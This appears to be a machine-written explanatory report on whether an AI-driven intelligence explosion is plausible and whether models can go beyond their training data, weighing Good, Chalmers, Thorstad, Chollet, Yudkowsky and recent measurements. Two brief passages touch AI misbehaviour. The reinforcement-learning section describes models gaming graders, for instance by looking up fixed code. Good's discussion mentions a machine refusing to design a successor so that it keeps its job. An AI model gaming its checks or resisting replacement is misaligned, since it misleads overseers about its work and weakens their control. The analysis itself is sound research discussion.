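# Whether an intelligence explosion is plausible, and whether AI can go beyond its training data

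## How AI models are built and why the two questions are linked

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that would compress years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off a chain of improvements. The firms that build the leading AI systems now use those systems to help build the next ones. Any such loop is called recursive self-improvement, even if people take part in it and progress doesn't speed up.

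Sceptics often answer that an AI model learns from what people have written, so it can only rearrange what people already know. Whether an explosion is plausible depends partly on whether this claim is true, and the answers to both questions depend on how developers make these models.

### From weights to agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a connection strength, called a weight, and passes on a result. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them a little in the direction that would have made the network's latest errors smaller. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s example of an image model, the first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces and objects. The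 weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The network reads a passage cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model with 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active at a time, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

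The sceptic's claim rests on that penalty. A model gets the lowest average penalty by matching its training distribution, meaning the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind occurs. Where people usually write something false, the best prediction is the same falsehood, and nothing in pretraining rewards the model for being right instead.

Later stages of training, called post-training, can change what a model is trained to do, though some still train it to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because the teacher has to exist already.

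Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) describes how developers use it, based on interviews with 18 people in the industry. The model gets a task, such as a software project with a bug and some failing tests, and makes a number of attempts. A grader, typically automatic, runs the tests and scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the strategies in the successful attempts more likely. When an automatic check can determine success, this is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Developers started with mathematics and coding, and have since built imitation spreadsheets, shopping sites and financial terminals for models to practise on.

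A solution that no human has ever written earns the same reward as one from a textbook if it passes the tests. Cheating can earn that reward too, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed worried a great deal about models that game the grader, for instance by looking up the repaired code in a later version of the project. If a model's attempts at a task all fail or all pass, it learns nothing from the task because there is no difference in results to learn from. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on things the model can already do occasionally, although a model that starts at 0% on a task can become able to solve it after training on easier ones.

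Training of this kind helped produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It also made agents more useful. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. Software called scaffolding gives the model a goal, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give an example in *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic. A routine upgrade at the company had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

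### What the computing power is for

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train models, to run them once they are trained (called inference), and to run experiments that show which ideas are worth putting into the next model. These experiments use a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

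Most of the research budget goes on finding out what works, though the figures cover only three companies and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending.

Inference is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving its users. Automated research would blur this division, because a company that hands its research to AI agents has to use the same stock of chips to run both the agents and the experiments they propose.

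### More compute and better software

AI progress has two sources. Developers can use more compute, or they can get more out of the compute they have.

The compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's list of key findings. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026).

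The second source is software, which here covers algorithms, code and training data. Anson Ho explains the usual way to measure it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If a new method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the training compute, its efficiency gain is 10, and

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

Software quality is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. For example, an open model called gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far better on a standard test of knowledge. Ho's best guess is that a year of software gains is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, but his 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and he calls the evidence shoddy. Published estimates of this factor range from about 1.1 to 300. If it is ten, and compute itself grows fivefold in a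 year, that year's progress equals a 50-fold increase in compute with last year's methods.

Other estimates of the software share are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance about threefold a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. One forecaster's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), is a 6.3-fold gain from software and a 4.5-fold gain from compute. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are calculated using logarithms, which puts software at 55% of the total. Overall, software seems to account for roughly half of progress, and quite possibly more.

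The distinction matters because the two sources feed back at very different speeds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the current debate is therefore about a software-driven explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code running on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

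### Why one question depends on the other

To build a system better than the best existing one, someone has to find something the existing system's makers did not know, such as a new network design, a better mix of training data, or a flaw in the standard recipe. A model that could only recombine human work could still speed up research by writing the code, running the experiments and sorting the results. But it would depend on people for anything really new, so the supply of human ideas would eventually limit how fast research could go. Favaro and Clark accept a version of this argument. They write that without the judgement to choose which problems to work on, Claude is a capable assistant and not a system that could drive AI progress by itself.

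Training data also connects the two questions. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. If models could learn only from human examples, they would have less left to learn as they approached the best human work. An intelligence explosion that went far past that level would need models to learn from something else, and the obvious candidate is their own attempts, once those have been checked.

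AI research may not need much originality. Favaro and Clark argue that "eureka" ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never develops good research judgement, they expect acceleration to compound, because each person can steer far more work than before.

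This is a company's account of its own field, and it does not quantify where past gains came from. Researchers at MIT FutureTech have tried to do so, and their results, which they summarise in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, conflict with that account. Most of the innovations they tested made little difference, and together these account for less than 10% of the total efficiency gain they project for 2025. Ho explains that most of the gain came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and from a new rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. Both changes help more at larger scale. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be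 more than 20,000 times as efficient.

If those numbers are right, a loop that only refined existing methods would miss the most important steps. But the numbers rely on a bold extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and they leave out post-training. Ho suspects that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress is really better data, which companies get through steady, expensive work. And one of the two big changes was a better ratio of text to weights, which is the kind of improvement that patient experiments can find without a flash of insight. So incremental recombination could plausibly drive much of AI research, perhaps for years, even if the occasional large step had to come from elsewhere.

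Originality alone would not cause an intelligence explosion. A system could discover new theorems every day and still speed up AI research very little if most of the research time is spent waiting for experiments to finish.

As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, while people still choose most of the goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released in February and based on evidence published before December 2025, included mathematical and scientific problems that need novel insight in its list of things most experts thought AI could not do. AI systems have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

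This report takes the argument for an intelligence explosion one premise at a time. It starts with what Good claimed and what people now mean by the term, since some of the disagreement is only about words. It then covers what would count as going beyond the training data, whether models learn rules that hold outside their examples, and whether search combined with checkable answers produces new knowledge. The next topic is how much of AI research AI systems can do. Even if they can do most of it, the loop might fade because new ideas get harder to find, or stall for lack of chips, data or human work. The report covers both possibilities, then how fast the loop could run and where it would stop if it neither fades nor stalls. The last sections cover the record of past predictions, which gives some idea of how far to trust anyone's answers, and a verdict on the evidence as a whole.

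## Good's argument and the meanings of "intelligence explosion"

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly follow. He gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

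1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step doesn't follow without at least three more premises, which Good left unstated:

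- Designing AI systems, with all the experiments and judgement this takes, is among the things the machine does better than people.
- Each machine can design a successor that is better by a useful amount, and these gains don't dwindle from one machine to the next.
- Nothing blocks the sequence. The machines are willing to design successors, someone has the materials to build them, and each round is short enough for the whole series to deserve the name "explosion".

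By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing AI. This makes his starting point harder to reach than necessary. A system that was excellent at AI research could start the loop even if it were bad at poetry or law, while a system that beat people at everything except choosing experiments might not.

Good offers less support for the premise about useful gains. He thought it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Good (1962) had already guessed that a small percentage increase in cost would take a machine from the level of a baby to that of the baby Newton. Both guesses concern the cost of the first very able machine, not how much each later machine could improve on the one before it.

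Good mentions a possible obstacle to the sequence from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This answer addresses the machine's motives but not a shortage of equipment.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made most of these premises explicit. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each of the later steps.

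Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Brain emulation (simulating a brain in detail) isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point a closer simulation is no cleverer. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's models come from machine learning, so the step from AI to AI+ looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

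The step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's argument as an induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its maker AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then n steps multiply intelligence by at least δⁿ. With δ = 1.1, a 100-fold increase takes 49 generations.

The induction relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks the thesis is perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument, and gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. But the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for as many generations as it takes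 to reach AI++.

The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where repeated multiplication looks like steady addition. He therefore gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes there is an ability G, such as programming, for which more G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also assumes there is an ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises whenever G rises enough. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, G will explode and H will rise too.

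Chalmers lists three kinds of obstacles. Structural obstacles would stop G from amplifying itself. People may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may diminish. Correlation obstacles would leave the world with programs that are excellent at writing programs but good at little else. Manifestation obstacles, such as disasters, resource shortages, a lack of desire to build the next system, and deliberate prevention, would stop people or machines from using abilities they have. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

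Chalmers calls manifestation obstacles "defeaters", and he concludes only that AI++ will arrive if there are none. A shortage of chips counts as a defeater, although he notes that one could also say that a system without enough resources lacks the ability in the first place. Many people who doubt that a software-driven explosion will happen expect this shortage, so they could accept his conclusion without changing their minds.

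### Whether the gains would keep coming

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving systems will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds very little of it in Chalmers.

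Chalmers supports proportionality mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything. These objections seem right, and they leave proportionality as an assumption.

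Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the gains to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are as hard for a machine to catch as for a person. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. The supply of energy and the size of atoms limit hardware. Finally, he says algorithms may already be close to the best achievable performance.

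That last possibility now looks remote. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The fishing argument is harder to dismiss, but it establishes only that ideas get harder to find. The loop could still accelerate if AI improved the researchers faster than ideas became harder to find, and measurements are needed to settle whether it would.

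Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considered an extreme form of diminishing returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A system that put work w into improving itself would get back only log(w) if most problems required searching through exponentially many possibilities. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and after that almost nothing changes. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

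Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against a universal law of logarithmic returns. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not require exponentially more evolution. People have also never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI system could. This is fair evidence against a universal law, but weak evidence about AI research, which searches over different designs in a different way. Yudkowsky himself describes his short version of the argument as incredibly oversimplified.

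Thorstad's remaining evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But performance in chess and Go is measured by Elo rating, on which every gain of a given size multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers conceded this problem of scales, which weakens arguments on both sides. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by measuring software quality in training compute, which has natural units.

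How far AI would have to improve matters as much as how the gains shrink. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections apply to sustained growth that leads to machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. They apply much less to a burst that fits five years of AI progress into one and then fades, though such a burst would still be enough to cause trouble.

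### Whether intelligence can grow apart from its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, doubts that a machine could increase its intelligence by itself at all. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that the idea comes from a misunderstanding of both intelligence and self-improving systems. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

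Chollet argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes that there is no general intelligence, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. His critics are clearly right that the theorem doesn't support this, because it gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and the real world has plenty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed to see such a trivial theorem put to this use. Yudkowsky illustrates generality with Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The rule soon adapts to a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, or 7%, and on a fair coin it does only slightly worse than a rule that always predicts 50%. It is more general than a rule that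 always predicts 73%, and a person who can also spot alternating heads and tails is more general still.

Chollet's argument about culture is better. People with exceptional IQs don't have proportionally exceptional power, and a clever child who grew up in the jungle would achieve little. Chollet says most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He concludes that it will take a whole civilisation to create a superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able to create a better one than any single person is.

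Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so differences between them don't show what a very different brain could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed the whole human tradition of Go in three days by playing against itself. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together, which suggests that human groups pool their abilities badly.

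These replies refute the claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation at anything, but they don't show that AI research is like Go, where a program knows the rules and learns who won as soon as a game ends. An AI researcher has to run experiments on real chips and wait for the results. Yudkowsky allows for this, guessing that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50-fold. So even a leading proponent expects outside delays like these to remove 95% of the gain, although a 50-fold speedup would still be enormous.

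Chollet's last argument is that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Better manufacturing robots make better robots, and empires use their armies to conquer the means to raise more armies, but bottlenecks and counter-reactions hold such systems to linear growth or an S-shaped curve. He writes that science has also progressed linearly. In an interview clip from the AI Podcast, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but expects another part of the system to become the bottleneck.

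Yudkowsky's counterexample is the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around bottlenecks. This growth disproves a law of linear growth, but it doesn't support an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he treats the same steady growth as evidence for a rival view, "intelligence combustion", in which AI speeds up the economy gradually. He largely agrees that science has recently progressed at a linear rate, but he blames human bureaucracies and wouldn't expect them to hamper a single unified agent. He gives no evidence in the reply that bureaucracies are the cause.

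### Five things that people run together

Part of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Yudkowsky grants that the world is full of it if the term covers any process with a positive feedback loop. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, limits the term to AI but includes loops that soon die out. Cunningham and colleagues note that Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. To avoid the confusion, Cunningham and colleagues separately define several ideas that often go by the one name.

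A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Most technologies have one, and AI has had one for a long time.

AI research could be fully automated without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define R&D as automatable when AI can, by itself, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Good inferred an explosion directly from a machine that could design better machines. The models by Cunningham and colleagues show why this is a mistake, because progress can fade even when AI does all the research if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short.

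Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up even while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Let A be software quality and Ȧ the rate at which researchers add to it, so that the growth rate is Ȧ/A. Let E be the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by 1%. If E is 0.8, each improvement makes further additions a little faster, but not by enough to keep up with the larger total, and the growth rate falls. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the acceleration sustains itself. In the simplest version of their model with AI in the loop,

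E = (direct effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of AI capability on Ȧ) × (effect of A on AI capability).

The direct effect measures whether past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier. The product measures the AI loop, in which better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. E can change over time, so an acceleration that is self-sustaining this year may not be next year.

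Growth is super-exponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. Thorstad points out that "accelerating" is ambiguous. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 gains more each time, but its percentage growth is constant, so it is only exponential. "Super-exponential" describes only the shape of a curve. AI progress could follow such a curve without any help from AI, simply because companies bought chips at an ever-increasing rate.

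A stricter meaning still is growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, in which machines that design computers double their own speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. If the intervals were instead 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, growth would also be super-exponential, but the total time would have no limit, so the curve would never reach infinity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. No physical system can do that, so their term describes how a model behaves, and a real system could follow the model only for a while. Thorstad notes that a famous 1960 model had the world's population becoming infinite by 2026.

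None of these definitions specifies how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because some of those neutrons emerged only after a delay, the reaction doubled every two minutes. With the same multiplication but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from an improved system to the next one it helps to build.

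### Three test cases

In one hypothetical case, an AI program helps engineers design chips, some of which will run its successor. In a second, a laboratory replaces all its researchers with AI, and progress then slows down. In a third, AI assistance makes research ten times as fast, but never faster than that. The last row of the table gives the broad sense of "intelligence explosion".

| | Chip-design program | Automated laboratory that slows | Steady tenfold speed-up |
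|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full automation of AI research | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | No | No | No |
| Super-exponential growth | No | Only during the switch to AI | Only while the speed-up arrives |
| Infinity in finite time | No | No | No |
| Years of advances in months | No | Possibly, for a while | Yes |

The chip-design program is the sort of loop Chollet has in mind. People still choose the goals, and a factory takes years to turn designs into chips.

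The slowing laboratory is more surprising, because it produces an explosion in the broad sense for several months even though its loop fizzles from the first day. Suppose software quality doubled every year under human researchers, and the automated laboratory achieves its first doubling in a month. Each later doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an E of about 0.74. The first five doublings take seven and a half months instead of five years. The fifteenth takes more than a year, so by then the laboratory is slower than the human researchers were.

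Cunningham and colleagues describe one way such a "growth spurt" might end. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, overall efficiency at most doubles.

If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Thorstad's bottleneck would produce a steady tenfold speed-up. Three years of progress would take less than four months, and a better AI would make no further difference. It would be odd to call this "no explosion" because it doesn't sustain its own acceleration, since governments and companies would have a tenth of the usual time to react. However, the pace might be hard to maintain, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

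A loop can also meet the strictest mathematical definition and yet, for decades, be far less dramatic than one that fizzles. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 1% less time than the last, the acceleration sustains itself, and mathematically the curve reaches infinity after exactly 100 years. But nearly ten years in, a doubling still takes almost 11 months, and hardly anyone would have noticed a change.

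It also matters which capabilities are accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could take off without the broad ones, perhaps along with mathematics and other work that is easy to check. This is a concrete form of Chalmers's worry that G might explode without H.

By their rough calculation, today's loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger. This doesn't rule out an explosion in the broad sense, because the fading laboratory and the steady tenfold speed-up would both count as one without crossing their threshold.

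## What counts as going beyond the training data

People who object that AI can only rearrange what people already know often put the objection in mathematical terms. They say that models interpolate, or fill the gaps between their training examples, and can't extrapolate beyond them. The difference is easy to see with one variable. Someone who has measured a child's height at ages four and eight can estimate the height at six quite well, but a straight line through those measurements would make the child over three metres tall at forty.

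A language model's input has thousands of variables, so "between" and "beyond" have several meanings. Today's models extrapolate almost all the time under one meaning, but hardly anything a model could write would count as extrapolation under another.

### The convex hull

The most exact definition uses the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

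Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that by this definition nearly every new case is extrapolation. This is because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out, the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies mostly near its surface, where a new point easily falls outside the hull of the earlier ones. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 99.4% of the volume.

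Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside their convex hull approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is below it. With 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. With 3,072, the number of values in a tiny colour picture, the threshold has 459 digits.

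Real pictures show much the same pattern. The three researchers fed photographs to a trained image network, which describes each one with 512 numbers, and kept a few of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs from a large standard collection lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Networks still label such photographs well, so being outside the hull is not a sign that a model will fail.

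Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. For example, the midpoint of an arc is between its ends along the arc, although it isn't on the straight line that joins them. He took small image networks whose last layer has 128 numbers and compressed these to eight, or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. He also found that being inside the hull mattered less than being close to a training picture. Networks were more likely to classify a test picture correctly the closer it was to one, and this relationship was strongest in the best networks.

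Compression can also hide extrapolation. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, as it does in higher dimensions, but Balestriero and colleagues found that standard methods of reducing such shapes to two dimensions lose this information. This objection applies less to Bonnasse-Gahot's compression, which preserved what the network needed for its task. Still, the same model can interpolate in one space and extrapolate in another. The hull result refutes the literal claim that models can't leave the region their data covers, but it doesn't rule out the more serious worry that they do well only near familiar examples.

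### Other ways of being outside

A second group of definitions starts from the training distribution. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) separates cases that are more or less common than in training from cases that lie entirely outside it. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second kind, using a toy language in which every sequence is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. A very long sequence may be rare but is still possible, while one that begins abaa is impossible because no a can follow a b. A model can still continue abaa sensibly by adding two b's, which makes the counts match.

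Pretraining doesn't determine what a model will do with abaa. The penalty depends only on sequences that occur in the training data, so two models can both have a perfect score and continue abaa differently. Reizinger and colleagues' model matched the counts in 43.7% of such cases, and they could raise or lower that rate substantially without changing its score on ordinary sequences. The data allows either outcome, so whether a model extends the rule depends on which solution the network's design and training method happen to favour.

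It is hard to call any sequence of ordinary text strictly impossible, since somebody might write almost anything. But Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences that are vanishingly rare rather than impossible. A model can match the training distribution arbitrarily closely and still lack an ability that shows up only on those sequences.

Three more senses come up in arguments about AI. A case can be a new combination of known parts, such as a soup recipe written as a tax return. It can be longer or harder than any example but follow the same rules. Or it can be something no person knew.

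The last sense compares the model with humanity rather than with its training data, so it can conflict with all the others. Yesterday's football scores are outside a model's data, although millions of people know them. Nobody has ever known the sum of two randomly chosen 60-digit numbers, but anyone could work it out by hand.

Three examples show how much the senses differ. The first is a proof, built from known results, that solves a problem open for decades. The second is a list-sorting program in a language that somebody invented yesterday and explained in the prompt. The third is the sum of two 60-digit numbers, computed by a model whose training data included no sums of numbers longer than 40 digits.

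| Sense of "outside" | Proof | Program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Rare but possible in training | Yes | Yes, if some of the data introduces new languages | Yes, if the 40-digit limit was an accident |
| Impossible in training | No | Only if the data rules out something the language needs | Yes, if the limit was a rule |
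| New combination of known parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Longer or harder than any example | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Unknown to any person | Yes | The program is new, the method is old | Yes, but trivially |

The proof matters most, yet it might look ordinary relative to the training distribution, because each line could resemble thousands of lines in textbooks. The sum can be outside the training data in more senses than the proof, but nobody would care about it. An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can find useful things that people don't know and would struggle to find. A better training method would count even if all its parts were familiar. AI systems have already settled old open problems in mathematics, so the claim that they can't produce new knowledge is false, even if what they did counts as "interpolation" in some sense.

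### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, who did early work on language models in 2018 and teaches a well-known online course in machine learning, defended the sceptical view on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in March 2026. He uses a language model to type about 90% of his new code, and he thinks models are good at creative combination. In his own research, though, he sees a model go from very clever to not understanding the most basic premises several times a day. He takes this to mean that the model has left its training data. He compares a model to a curve fitted to points, which veers off wildly where the points end.

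His best example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler in Rust, a newer language, without giving it the source code of any existing compiler. Howard objects that Claude's training data contained such code many times over, so writing one in Rust only combined two familiar things. He adds that Claude's compiler repeats a design choice from LLVM, a widely used compiler system. LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers that choice a mistake, and according to Howard no other compiler shares it.

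The repeated mistake is good evidence that Claude drew on LLVM in this instance. The daily failures are weaker evidence of a failure to extrapolate, because a failure to interpolate looks the same to the user. A model may do badly on an ordinary task because its training data had few good examples, its design suits the task poorly, or the user left out necessary information. For example, language models have long been poor at spatial reasoning, and any of these could be the reason, as could a failure to extrapolate from text to physical space.

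The claim that models fail outside their training data can also be stretched to explain any result after the fact. If every combination of everything people have written counts as "inside", it is hard to name anything outside, and "it must have left its data" only means that the model failed. Testing the claim requires a list of outside tasks, drawn up before anyone runs the model. One of Howard's observations could be tested this way. He says that when he wants a design that departs from existing ones, the model gives him an old design that is similar only on the surface.

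The comparison with a curve doesn't show that models can never extrapolate. A wiggly curve goes far wrong beyond its last point, but if the points follow a straight line, a straight line fitted to them stays right however far it is extended. Whether a model can extrapolate therefore depends on whether it has found the rule behind its examples. Howard himself says nobody yet knows how far combination can go when the data covers so much of human knowledge.

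### Why secret training data makes the claim hard to test

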